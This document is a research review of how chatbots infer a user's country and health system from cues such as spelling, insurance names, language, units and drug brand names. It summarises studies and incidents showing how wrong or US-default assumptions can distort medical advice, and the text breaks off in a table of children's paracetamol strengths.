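The two researchers gave the same label to 62 of the 150 reviews, or 41%. The reported kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 27% by chance, given how often each used each label. Their agreement therefore exceeded chance by 14 percentage points out of a possible 73, which gives a kappa of about 0.19.

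The reviews did contain clues, despite the low kappa. Compared with the places' actual locations, the two researchers' labels had kappas of 0.506 and 0.329, both better than chance. Indian reviews were the easiest to identify, and the researchers recognised 64% and 88% of them. In half of their 88 disagreements, one chose Australian and the other British. Neither was a native speaker of Australian English, which may explain part of the confusion. The locations are also imperfect labels, because someone who reviews a café in Sydney may have grown up in Leeds.

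Software also makes mistakes when distinguishing Australian, Indian and British English. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell them apart. On held-out text similar to its training data, it scored 0.766 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three varieties equal weight and has a maximum of 1. It could do worse on health questions because they differ from that text, so a designer should test such a classifier on real health questions before relying on it.

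### What the older contests measured

Researchers have run contests on telling American from British English for more than a decade, with very different results. In a 2014 contest that used short excerpts from news articles, the best accuracy was 63.94%, according to *The WiLI benchmark dataset for written language identification* (2018). Guessing would give 50%.

Mislabelled texts partly explain the low score. Goutte, Léger and colleagues (2016) explain in *Discriminating Similar Languages* that newspapers had often republished each other's articles, so a British text could carry an American label. The organisers dropped the British and American English pair the following year.

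The contests also showed that these systems can transfer poorly from one kind of text to another. For other groups of similar languages and varieties, one team's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9% when it added training text from outside the contest. Goutte and colleagues think this happened because systems partly learn the topics and genre of a collection. The winning 2014 system's accuracy also fell, from 95.7% to 90.2%, on the next year's test, which had much shorter sentences.

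*N-GrAM* (Basile, Dwyer and colleagues, 2017), a contest entry, got a much better result for English. It distinguished Twitter users from Australia, Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States with 89.88% accuracy, while random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. But the system had about 100 tweets from each person, probably more than a thousand words, and it could use place names. Ordinary words were informative too, since leaving out every word that began with a capital letter made almost no difference to the accuracy of a simpler version.

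Basile and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a chatbot that remembers months of conversation than to one that sees a single question.

Many sentences contain nothing that identifies the writer's country. *Common Ground, Diverse Roots* (2024) describes how researchers relabelled some of the English, Spanish and Portuguese news sentences from this line of work and added a third option, "both or neither". A chatbot needs that option too, and it will often be the right one for short health questions.

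### Autocorrect, second languages and AI-written text

Autocorrect and voice dictation can give a user's words another country's spelling. If someone in Leeds has a phone keyboard set to American English, it may change "anaemia" to "anemia" without their noticing. Because American English is a common default, "anemia" is weaker evidence that a user is outside Britain than "anaemia" is that a user is outside the United States.

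People who learned English as a second language usually use the spelling they learned at school or see on their favourite websites. Many European schools teach British English, while American English is more common in classrooms in Japan, South Korea and Latin America. A German who writes "anaemia" gets care in the German health system, not the British or American one. Similarly, the man who moved from Brazil to Manchester may keep writing "color" for the rest of his life.

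AI-written text is a newer problem, because people increasingly ask a chatbot to tidy a message before they send it, and the tidied version tends to look American. Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten language models to answer 600 questions in about 50 words each. When the prompt asked only for "English", DIALIGN classed between 66% and 79% of each model's answers as American. When it asked for British English, between 30% and 70% were still classed as American. DIALIGN's errors can explain some of these, but not most. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so newer ones may follow the instruction better.

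Training data probably contributes to this default. Nayeem and Rafiei counted words from their list in six large text collections used for the first stage of training, and American forms were more common in all six. The same was true of all 21 public datasets they checked from the later stages, which train models to follow instructions and suit users' preferences. In those 21 datasets, 76% of the 28.9 million matching words were American. The models they tested also assigned a higher probability to sentences with an American form than to the same sentences with the British one.

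Regional expressions can also disappear when a model rewrites text. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) gave five small open models texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and asked for more professional and grammatical versions. One model changed "Kindly do the needful" to "Please complete the task". Across the five models, rewriting removed 37.1% of the distinctive words and 71.5% of the expressions of politeness and social relationship.

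The direction of the effect is more reliable than these percentages. The paper's headline rate of erasure is 10.26%, but its counts for this kind of request give a rate of 53.1%, and it doesn't reconcile the two. Even so, a polished message is a poor guide to how its sender normally writes. If a message looks AI-written, a chatbot should give its spelling very little weight.

### Insurance and institutions

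A reference to an insurer or a health service is usually much better evidence than spelling, because it concerns the health system itself. How good depends on how many systems use the name. From the narrowest to the broadest:

1. Some names belong to one part of a country. OHIP is the public insurance plan of Ontario, and Medi-Cal is California's version of Medicaid.
2. Others belong to one country or nearly so. Medicaid, which covers Americans on low incomes, exists only in the United States. (It also suggests that the user has a low income, so it is sensitive information.) An NHS number points to England or Wales.
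3. A few names have different meanings in two or three countries. "Medicare" is the most important.
4. General terms such as "GP", "copay" and "public hospital" fit many countries.

A user who mentions a "GP" (general practitioner) is unlikely to be in the United States, but could be in Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand or South Africa. Dutch and Danish people also often use the term for their own family doctors when they write in English. Access to GPs differs between these countries. A patient in England registers with one practice and sees a GP free of charge. An Australian can usually choose any practice but may have to pay, and many adults in Ireland pay for every visit.

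A copay is the part of a bill that an insured patient pays. The word suggests the United States, especially alongside "in-network" or "prior authorization". But English speakers in Japan and South Korea also use it for the patient's share under public insurance, and Indian insurers use it in their policies.

"Public hospital" is even weaker evidence. Australia, Ireland, Singapore, India and Brazil have both public and private hospitals that patients need to tell apart, and some American counties also run public hospitals. The phrase is mild evidence against Britain, where people would more often just say "the hospital".

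### The two Medicares

In the United States, Medicare is federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. In Australia, Medicare is the public insurance scheme for the whole population. Canadians also use "medicare" informally for their public insurance, although their cards normally carry the name of a provincial plan.

When a user mentions Medicare, the rest of the message often shows whether they mean the American or the Australian program. "Part D" and "Medicare Advantage" are American terms, while "bulk billing", in which the doctor accepts Medicare's payment in full, is Australian. Age also helps. A parent who mentions a four-year-old's Medicare card is almost certainly in Australia, because very few American children qualify. A healthy 30-year-old whose card has expired is almost certainly there too, since American Medicare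 cards have no expiry date.

Without such details, a weaker cue such as spelling can help. "Haemoglobin" on its own fits a dozen countries, but alongside "Medicare" it makes Australia by far the most likely. A 70-year-old who writes "I'm on Medicare, is 5.8% prediabetes?" gives no spelling clue, so the chatbot would have to fall back on how many of its users live in each country.

### What "NHS" leaves open

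"NHS" normally means the United Kingdom, but the four nations run their health services separately. Northern Ireland's is officially called Health and Social Care, although people there often call it "the NHS".

The user's UK nation rarely matters for an HbA1c of 5.8%, but it does for a fasting glucose of 5.9 mmol/L, which England and Scotland classify differently. Prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while many adults in England pay a charge for each item. NICE and the Scottish Medicines Consortium decide separately which new drugs their health services should offer, and they sometimes disagree.

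A patient with an NHS number is probably registered in England or Wales, because patients in Scotland have a CHI number and those in Northern Ireland have a Health and Care Number. A chatbot still has to check whose number it is, since a user in Toronto could be asking about a parent in Leeds.

A medical AI must also distinguish between using a service and talking about it. "My NHS consultant wants to repeat the test" is strong evidence that the user is receiving care in Britain. "Would the NHS have caught this earlier?" could come from an American who has just read a news story, or from a British person who now lives in Spain.

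### Currency, emergency numbers and place names

A dollar sign fits the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong, and several Latin American countries use the same sign for their pesos. The pound sign usually means Britain. The euro makes Britain and the United States unlikely, but some twenty countries use it and they have separate health systems.

An emergency number is not always enough to identify a user's country. 911 works in Canada and Mexico as well as the United States, and people elsewhere know it from films. 999 reaches an ambulance in Britain, Ireland and Hong Kong. 000 is Australia's number. The most dangerous overlap is 111, which is an advice line in Britain but the emergency number in New Zealand.

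Place names can be very strong evidence, though many towns share a name. London is also a city in Ontario, Perth is in both Scotland and Australia, and Birmingham is in both England and Alabama. A place may also be where the user was born, went on holiday or had one operation. A user who writes "I live in Perth and my GP bulk bills" has said where they live, and the reference to bulk billing shows that they mean the Australian Perth.

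The table assumes that users are writing about their own care.

| Cue | Suggests | Makes unlikely | Commonest false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colour" | Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Nigeria and others | United States | Assuming Britain |
| "Anaemia", "haemoglobin" | The same group, but less often Canada | United States | Assuming Britain |
| "Color", "anemia" | United States; "anemia" also Canada | Little, because of autocorrect and AI-written text | Taking a keyboard setting for a country |
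| "Colour" with "anemia" | Canada | United States | Missing that autocorrect changed one word |
| "A&E" | Britain, Ireland, Hong Kong, Singapore | United States, Canada | Assuming Britain |
| "ER" | United States, Canada | Little | Missing that the user learned it from television |
| "GP" | Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa | United States | Assuming free care |
| "Copay" | United States | Britain | Overlooking Japan, South Korea and India |
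| "Public hospital" | Countries with distinct public and private hospitals | Britain, weakly | Assuming that care there is free |
| "Medicaid" | United States | All others | Taking a question about the programme for membership |
| "Medicare" | United States, Australia | Britain, Ireland, New Zealand | Assuming the United States |
| "NHS" | United Kingdom | Most others | Assuming England |
| "NHS number" | England, Wales | Scotland, Northern Ireland | Overlooking that it belongs to a relative |
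| $ | United States, Canada, Australia and others | Britain, the euro countries | Assuming the United States |
| £ | United Kingdom | United States, the euro countries | Overlooking private treatment during a visit |
| 911 | United States, Canada, Mexico | Little | Assuming that the number works where the user is |
| 111 | Britain, New Zealand | United States, Canada | Confusing the advice line with the ambulance number |
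| A town or city | The country it is in | Others, unless they share the name | Taking a trip or a birthplace for home |

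## What language models do with these cues

The language of a message is often a stronger cue than its spelling. Most people who write in Japanese live in Japan, while someone who writes "colour" could live in any of a dozen countries. Language is also the cue whose effect on medical advice researchers have tested most directly.

### Emergency advice in six languages

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model from May 2026, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic. The 38-year-old patient had a two-week headache that painkillers didn't relieve, worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms fit anything from a tension headache to dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong chose them because the right action was uncertain, which left room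 for other information to influence the advice.

The model had to choose between the emergency room (ER), a doctor's appointment and self-care. It also rated the severity from 1 to 10 and gave its reasoning. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, Wong ran every version 30 times. Wong then repeated the six versions with a location anchor, a sentence telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

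| Language | ER advice, no location | ER advice, US anchor | Mean severity, no location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% | 7.7 |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% | 8.0 |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% | 7.8 |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% | 8.0 |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% | 8.0 |

When the prompt gave no location, the model recommended the ER in 9 of the 30 English runs and in none of the Hindi or Japanese runs. The 95% confidence intervals are 16.7% to 47.9% for English and 0% to 11.4% for each of the other two, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The Chinese and Spanish rates fall in between, and 30 runs are too few to distinguish them from the English rate or from the Hindi and Japanese rates.

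The model gave nearly the same severity ratings in all six languages. Its ratings were lowest in English, yet it recommended the ER most often in English and Arabic. Milder ratings therefore don't explain why it recommended the ER less often to Japanese speakers.

Wong also added other locations to the English version. The ER rate fell from 30% to 0% with Mumbai and to 6.7% (2 of 30 runs) with Tokyo. The Tokyo result is less certain because its confidence interval overlaps with the one for English alone, though Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04.

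When Gemini translated the Japanese message into English and then assessed the translation, it recommended the ER in 36.7% of runs, which is about the English rate. The Japanese message must have contained enough information to produce that advice, so a badly written Japanese prompt is unlikely to explain the 0%.

The model's stated reasoning never mentioned location, so reading it would not have revealed any silent inference about where the user was. In every language, the reasoning described possible raised pressure in the skull, a risk of optic nerve swelling, and the need for an MRI scan. The reasoning comes last in Wong's list of output fields, so the model probably wrote its recommendation before explaining it.

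### Does the model assume a country?

Wong proposes that the model infers a country from the language and then follows that country's habits. That would mean a clinic visit first for Japan and readier use of the ER for the United States, partly because American doctors worry about lawsuits. The results for English prompts with Asian locations support this. The rate for English prompts that mentioned Tokyo was close to the rate for Japanese prompts, and the rate for those that mentioned Mumbai matched the rate for Hindi prompts.

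The results with the US anchor fit less well with the idea that language matters only because it suggests a country. If that were so, all six versions should get about the same rate once the prompt names the country. Instead, the rates ran from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, and the gap between the highest and lowest language grew from 30 percentage points to almost 57. The intervals for English (24.6% to 57.7%) and Chinese (83.3% to 99.4%) are far apart, so language still had a large effect when the prompt named the country.

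The Arabic result is also hard to explain. The rate without a location was the same as in English, but Wong doesn't say which Arabic-speaking country the model would have assumed, or why that country's habits would produce the American rate.

Location clearly influenced the advice, but language must also have worked in some other way. Nobody has tested how, though there are some plausible candidates:

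- A US location may carry more weight in a Chinese message, where it is a surprise, than in an English one, where the model may have assumed it already.
- The model may associate a Chinese speaker in the United States with a visitor or new arrival who has no regular doctor, for whom the ER is the practical choice.
- Wong wrote only one version in each language, and no native speakers or medical professionals independently checked that the six were equivalent. The headache may simply sound worse in some of them.
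- Models may assess the same case differently in different languages. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) compared English with French. In identifying the cause of an illness, Llama-405B scored 0.87 points higher in English on average, with median scores of 17 in English and 16 in French. For OpenAI's o3, the difference was 0.26 points and could have been chance.

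Wong's experiment also had no neutral control, such as an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so some of the change could come from adding any instruction at all. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since the Tokyo and Mumbai anchors lowered the rate in English while the US anchor raised it in the other languages.

Even the prompts without a location contained a cue, because the instructions were always in English and offered "ER", a mainly North American term, as an option. A cleaner experiment would use neutral wording and combine every language with every location, including Japanese with Tokyo, which Wong didn't run. If the model already assumed Japan when prompted in Japanese, adding Tokyo shouldn't change the result.

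Wong acknowledges that the study covers only one model and one case, and doesn't compare the model with doctors in each country. It therefore can't show whether 0% is right for Japan or 30% is too low for the United States. Wong writes that a Japanese speaker in Tokyo should get advice that suits Japanese health care, but headache with worsening vision and morning nausea may need urgent attention anywhere. The model also labelled the case as an emergency, urgent or routine each time. Wong doesn't report those labels, which matter because an urgent appointment today is much closer to ER advice than a routine one next month.

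Wong recommends stating the patient's country in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model), or asking the user when the country is unknown. The results suggest that stating the country would change the advice a great deal, but that English and Chinese speakers in the same American city would still get different advice.

### American and British wording

For someone like the man in Manchester who still writes "color", it matters whether a model changes its answer because of that spelling.

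*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a case of implicit personalisation, in which a model infers something about the user from the wording of a message and adapts its answer. Its example is "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American football, which is brown. A user who writes "colour" more likely means the black and white ball used in soccer.

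Jin and colleagues describe the process with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the text to its meaning, and another from the text to the user's inferred background. Both the meaning and the background can then affect the answer. If a model personalises, changing the background while keeping the meaning the same should change the probabilities of its possible answers:

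P(answer | background set to American) ≠ P(answer | background set to British)

Jin and colleagues changed the wording of questions because the background a model infers is hard to find and change inside the model. They collected 203 pairs of American and British words, such as "color" and "colour" or "metro" and "tube". GPT-4 worked words from one variety into each question, and the researchers then swapped them for their counterparts. Half of the 1,650 questions were factual and half were about opinions. They covered the economy, lifestyle, media and technology, politics, and social life, but not health.

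Seven models answered both versions of the questions. Jin and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1, using GPT-4 to judge free-text answers. The models' scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.85, and the researchers concluded that all seven personalised their answers.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores, because Jin and colleagues don't report how similar a model's answers are when it gets the same prompt twice. If two answers to the same American question also had an average similarity of 0.85, the British words would have had no effect.

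The statistical test doesn't solve this problem. It checks whether the median similarity is below a threshold, M₀, but the paper never gives its value. If M₀ was close to 1, two answers could mean almost the same thing and still count as evidence of personalisation. In the scoring examples given to GPT-4, "As often as I can" and "Quite often, I'm always willing" get 4 out of 5 for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1 that would be 0.75 or 0.8, depending on the conversion, and all seven models scored higher.

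The paper also says that GPT-4 personalised most, but its similarity score of 0.85 was the joint highest, which means its answers changed least.

A better measure would subtract the ordinary variation:

cue effect = similarity for identical prompts − similarity for prompts with swapped words

If identical prompts gave 0.92 and swapped ones gave 0.85, the cue effect would be 0.07. Wong's 30 runs per version likewise show how much the advice varies when the prompt stays the same.

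The models in this study are now old. Researchers have long known that software can often tell American from British English in edited news, but they still don't know whether current models answer health questions differently depending on which of the two a user writes in.

Jin and colleagues also propose three questions for deciding whether a use of implicit personalisation is acceptable. The first is whether the adapted answer does more good than a general one, and for whom. The second is whether using the person's background would break any law, such as a privacy or anti-discrimination rule. The third is whether people would accept the practice after public discussion, and whether users know about it and have consented. Silent inference does badly on user knowledge and consent even when the guess is right, because the user doesn't know the chatbot has made one.

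### Cues from an earlier conversation

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested how much an earlier conversation affects a chatbot's answer to a later question. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from an existing collection, which also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence. After each conversation, they added a question from a fixed list, always in the same words.

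Each model's list included 102 medical questions, such as whether someone who has had a headache for two days should go to the doctor. Others were about going to the emergency room, ignoring the symptom or treating it at home. The model could answer only "Yes" or "No". A doctor checked the symptoms to ensure that the right answer didn't depend on the person's demographics.

Kearney and colleagues recorded the probability of "Yes" directly from two models whose internal probabilities they could read, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). They therefore didn't need to run each prompt many times, and they avoided the random variation that makes Jin and colleagues' result hard to interpret.

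Both models' answers varied with who had written the earlier conversation. For Llama 3, the probability of "Yes" differed significantly between Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions. Kearney and colleagues tested five subjects, including medicine, law and salaries. Across these subjects, they found the models particularly sensitive to region of birth and region of residence, among other characteristics. Older users were less likely than younger users with the same symptoms to be advised to see a doctor.

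These shares probably overstate how often ordinary advice would change, because Kearney and colleagues selected the versions of the medical questions that each model was most uncertain about. They also counted every difference with a p-value below 0.05, and about five of the 102 questions would meet that threshold by chance in any one comparison.

A statistically significant difference could also be very small. Averaged over all questions, the differences by gender and ethnicity appear to have been roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a 50% probability to about 52.5%. That might change the answer in a close case, but not in most others.

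The study also groups users into regions as broad as "Asia" and "Americas", which puts users in the United States and Brazil together despite their different health systems. The effect of region could also come from what people talked about, since some may have named their country. Kearney and colleagues didn't examine which words or topics the models responded to. Their results are good evidence that an earlier conversation can affect medical advice, but don't show that a model used "colour" or "GP" to infer where someone gets care.

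Kearney and colleagues treat any difference between groups as a bias. That is reasonable for ethnicity, given the doctor's check, but less clearly so for region of residence, because asking whether to go to the emergency room is partly asking how to get care. Some differences between regions might be correct, but the study wasn't designed to distinguish useful adaptations from unfair ones.

### Questions that name no place

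When the correct answer to a question depends on the country but the question doesn't name one, a model's reply shows which country it treats as the default. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 such questions in 12 languages. Most of the questions are about topics such as currency, voltage or public holidays. The one closest to health care is about the national emergency number.

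Mor-Lan and colleagues measured how far the models favoured American answers:

US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

The expected share is above zero because countries sometimes have the same answer. For example, 911 is correct in both Mexico and the United States. In the 11 languages other than English, this overlap would make the US answer correct 26% of the time, but the models gave that answer in 50% of their replies. The average bias was therefore 24 percentage points, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

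In the group of questions that includes the emergency number, about 41% of replies gave the US answer, compared with an expected 10%. That group also covers subjects like driving and parliament, so the 41% is not an error rate for emergency numbers.

The 50% includes replies that were partly or wholly correct. In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave a correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. In 8.7%, it gave an answer that was correct in the United States and in some, but not all, of the other countries where people speak the language. For example, answering "911" in Spanish would be right for a user in Mexico but wrong for one in Spain, where the number is 112. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one.

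Models also favoured some countries within a language. In English, they named the United States more often than it was the correct answer, and Australia, New Zealand and South Africa less often. They generally did better on countries with more speakers. Someone in Auckland whose only cue is writing in English is therefore more likely than someone in Chicago to get an answer meant for another country.

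Training models to follow instructions seems to be one reason for the American answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared several open models before and after this training. Afterwards, the models listed more possible answers per question, and those that added the most also had the largest increases in US bias (a correlation of 0.95). Listing several countries can help a user, but these models often included the United States whether or not the language made it likely.

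Starting the prompt with a line that stated the country, such as "Locale: Mexico", didn't prevent all mistakes. Among models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors.

The same can happen with medical guidelines. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zeng and others in which ChatGPT didn't reliably give the right colorectal cancer screening advice for each country. Correctly guessing the user's health system helps only if the model can also give that system's rules accurately.

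Mor-Lan and colleagues used another language model to classify the replies, and people agreed with 92% of its judgements in a sample of 80. They tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. Only one of the 44 questions was related to health, so the study is better evidence of a general American default than of how often that default affects medical advice.

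Professionals also disagree about whether medical answers should vary with language at all. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adapting the answer, while medical professionals and language technology researchers were divided. American medical professionals leaned slightly towards adaptation, but their German and Spanish counterparts did not.

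Part of this disagreement may come from treating language and health system as the same thing. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Someone could, without contradiction, want two people in Madrid to get the same answer even if they write in different languages, and want Spanish speakers in Madrid and Buenos Aires to get different answers. Both preferences make the answer depend on where the person gets care, though the first sounds like consistency and the second like adaptation.

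### Location from the connection

Some chatbots can also get the user's location from outside the conversation. A device's internet address usually shows which country it is in, but a virtual private network (VPN) can make the connection appear to come from somewhere else.

In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, published by the news site The Verge in December 2025, Hart describes telling several chatbots from London that he had thoughts of hurting himself and asking for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave suitable British services. When he used a VPN to appear to be in another country, they gave suitable numbers for that country. His request named no location, so they almost certainly inferred the country from his connection rather than his wording.

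Other chatbots did worse. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI directed him to American crisis lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused to help, and when he removed the explicit mention of self-harm, it gave him services in Florida. Meta called this a technical glitch, and in a later check the chatbot gave local services. The company behind Earkick, a therapy app, said that the app's web version used American contacts when it had no location for the user.

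According to Hart, the chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all work out where he was when he asked them, but two of the four first gave him American services. Chatbots that gave the wrong numbers generally gave appropriate ones once he said he was in the UK, so they had the right information but didn't use it unprompted.

This was a journalist's test with only a few attempts per chatbot, so it can't show how often each one fails, and companies have changed their products since. But two chatbots from the same period could give different numbers to the same person because one used the internet connection and the other didn't. Anyone who compares models on such questions should record the network location and account settings as well as the prompt, because an apparent effect of spelling could come from the tester's internet address.

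The connection is good evidence for only some parts of an answer. For the Canadian on a trip to Tokyo, it would suggest the right emergency number but the wrong range for her HbA1c result.

### Units and drug names

There appears to be no published experiment, at least among computer-science preprints, that changes only the laboratory units or only the drug names in a health message and measures whether the advice changes. This is a serious gap because units and drug names are among the most useful cues in a medical conversation. A few examples come close, but none isolates the cue.

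In *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models*, Hussain and Grundy (2025) asked older versions of ChatGPT 20 questions about diabetes. One user reported a blood sugar of 25 without a unit. GPT-4 treated it as dangerously low, as if it were in mg/dL, and didn't ask which unit the user meant. In Australia, where the researchers work, the reading would normally be in mmol/L and dangerously high. The response is consistent with an American default, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 responds to the unit as a cue, because the message had no unit and nobody sent versions with each one.

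In an example from *SAFE* (2025), a user whose doctor had recommended ben-u-ron, a brand of paracetamol sold in Portugal and Germany, asked ChatGPT whether it was safe to take another pill. ChatGPT correctly identified the drug and gave a limit of 4,000 mg in 24 hours. *SAFE* cites a limit of 3,000 mg for this brand and suggests that American websites, which tend to give higher limits than European ones, may explain the difference. The limits in the sources *SAFE* checked range from 2,000 to 4,000 mg, so the reply was not clearly wrong everywhere. However, ChatGPT recognised the European brand name but didn't mention that the limit might differ in Europe.

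The missing experiment would be easy to run with the HbA1c message. One version could give the fasting glucose as 5.5 and another as 99. If, over enough repetitions, a chatbot called 5.8% prediabetes more often in the second version, the unit would have influenced its answer. Two more versions should state the country, one Canada and the other the United States. Without them, a chatbot that ignored the unit would look the same as one that detected it but had learned only the American range.

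## Harm from assuming the wrong health system

There appears to be no published account of an injury traced to a chatbot's wrong guess about a user's health system. Chatbot advice has hurt people for other reasons, including in two cases where the answer would have been wrong in any country. The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, describes an Irish man whom ChatGPT reassured about a sore throat. Months later, he learned he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. Digital Watch's *Elderly patient hospitalised after ChatGPT’s dangerous dietary advice* describes a man who developed bromide poisoning after the chatbot recommended sodium bromide.

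This lack of cases is only weak evidence that wrong guesses are harmless. When a chatbot guesses the user's country without saying so, neither the user nor a doctor who treats the consequences has much reason to ask which country it assumed.

The closest documented injuries occurred outside AI, when glucose meters displayed another country's unit and when a pharmacist dispensed another country's drug. These analogies show what can happen when someone acts on a number or name from the wrong system, but not how often a chatbot would cause that mistake.

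### Misread numbers

In the early 2000s, some home glucose meters could display either mg/dL or mmol/L, so that patients in different countries could see the unit they were used to. In 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration warned in its *Public Message on LifeScan Blood Glucose Meters* that users of three LifeScan models could accidentally change the unit while setting the date and time or, very rarely, by dropping the meter. Abbott's meters had a similar fault, and Rados (2006), in *Safety Alert on Blood Glucose Meters*, counted at least three companies with the problem.

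Suppose an American's meter has switched to mmol/L and shows 9.8. That is about 176 mg/dL, which is high for a fasting reading. But someone who expects mg/dL and overlooks the decimal point will read 98, which is normal. Overlooking the point multiplies the number by 10 instead of 18, so the user's glucose seems to be only 56% of its true level.

The opposite can happen in a country that uses mmol/L. If a meter has switched to mg/dL, its reading will look too large, and a user who assumes the decimal point is missing will overestimate their glucose.

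| Meter shows | User reads | True level | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 (mmol/L) | 98 mg/dL | 176 mg/dL | Leaves high glucose untreated |
| 5.5 (mmol/L) | 55 mg/dL | 99 mg/dL | Takes sugar without needing it |
| 99 (mg/dL) | 9.9 mmol/L | 5.5 mmol/L | Takes extra insulin, which can cause a dangerous low |
| 54 (mg/dL) | 5.4 mmol/L | 3.0 mmol/L | Leaves low glucose untreated |

The last two mistakes are the most urgent, because very low glucose can make a person confused or unconscious quickly.

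According to BioWorld, LifeScan received 40 reports of adverse events worldwide from early 2004 to mid-March 2005, a period when about 4.7 million people used the meters. Most involved temporarily high or low blood sugar, though some people needed medical attention. That is about one report for every 117,500 users, but many people who misread their meter would never have known or reported it.

Regulators still took the fault seriously. The FDA (2005) put Abbott's recall in Class I, its category for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death. It was particularly worried about pregnant women, because high blood sugar can harm the fetus. In its LifeScan message, the FDA also named children and older people as especially vulnerable. Health Canada's *Freestyle Blood Glucose Monitor System, Freestyle Mini Blood Glucose Monitor* (2005) rated Abbott's fault Type II,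 the middle of three hazard levels.

Users could notice the error because the meter displayed the unit beside the number. An Abbott spokeswoman told Rados that anyone familiar with their meter would realise the unit was wrong, but Rados noted reports of experienced users who had missed it.

In a later case, Trividia Health recalled a single meter because the factory had set it to mmol/L for an American customer. The meter went on the market in February 2019, and the FDA announced the recall in April 2020, according to the ACP's *Glucose meter recalled due to incorrect unit of measure* (2020). Trividia Health had no reports of injury, but warned that a patient who misread the meter could leave high glucose untreated and might die.

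When a user gives a number without a unit, a chatbot has to supply one. GPT-4 treated a blood sugar of "25" as dangerously low, an error that could lead someone with dangerously high glucose to eat sugar. The user might catch such an error if the reply includes "25 mg/dL", but is very unlikely to if it includes only "your blood sugar is very low".

### Misidentified drugs

The FDA compared the brand names of single-ingredient drugs sold in the United States and 28 other industrialised countries in 2003. It found 18 foreign products that shared one of 15 American brand names but contained a different active ingredient. Another 105 American names were so similar to foreign names that a pharmacist might confuse them.

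Pharmacy Times (2006) reported that Flomax, the brand name of a drug that treats an enlarged prostate in the United States, was the brand name of an anti-inflammatory in Italy. Urex was a brand name for a urinary infection medicine in the United States and for furosemide in Australia. A chatbot that assumed the American meaning could fail to warn an Australian user about dehydration, a risk of furosemide.

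The danger varied among the 18 products. Some treated the same condition as the American drug, and the FDA considered mix-ups unlikely for four of the names because the products came in different forms. The list is more than twenty years old, so a designer should check brand names against a current drug database.

It covered only prescription drugs, although people also ask chatbots about over-the-counter medicines. The FDA did mention one over-the-counter example, the sleeping aid Sominex, which contained diphenhydramine in the United States and promethazine in the United Kingdom.

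An American man nearly died after a pharmacist in Serbia gave him the wrong drug. He took Dilacor XR, a brand of diltiazem, for high blood pressure, and had run out while travelling. The pharmacist gave him Dilacor, which in Serbia was a brand of digoxin. Digoxin treats heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms, and doctors monitor its level with blood tests because too much is dangerous.

The man didn't notice the difference and kept taking the tablets after he got home. According to *Drug brand name may not have same ingredient in another country*, he also took an extra one each day because he felt his blood pressure medicine wasn't working. By the third day he had vomiting, headaches and chest pain. An emergency room doctor discovered the error, and the hospital gave him an antidote to digoxin.

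A chatbot could make the same mistake with no pharmacist involved. If a Serbian user asked whether to take a second Dilacor after missing a dose, a reply about diltiazem would concern the wrong drug. Inferring only that the user was outside the United States wouldn't identify the drug, because Dilacor was verapamil in Brazil and barnidipine in Argentina. The strength could help, since the Serbian tablets contained 0.25 mg and diltiazem capsules contain more than 100 mg, but the surest check is the active ingredient on the packet.

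### Children's doses in millilitres

The same drug can also be sold at different strengths in different countries. Parents usually measure liquid paracetamol in millilitres, but the amount of paracetamol in 5 mL varies between products.

| Product | Strength on the label | Paracetamol in 5 mL |
|---|---|---|
| UK infant liquid | 120 mg per 5 mL | 120 mg |
| UK "six plus" liquid | 250 mg per 5 mL | 250 mg |
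| US children's liquid | 160 mg per 5 mL | 160 mg |
| Canadian children's liquid | 160 mg per 5 mL | 160 mg |
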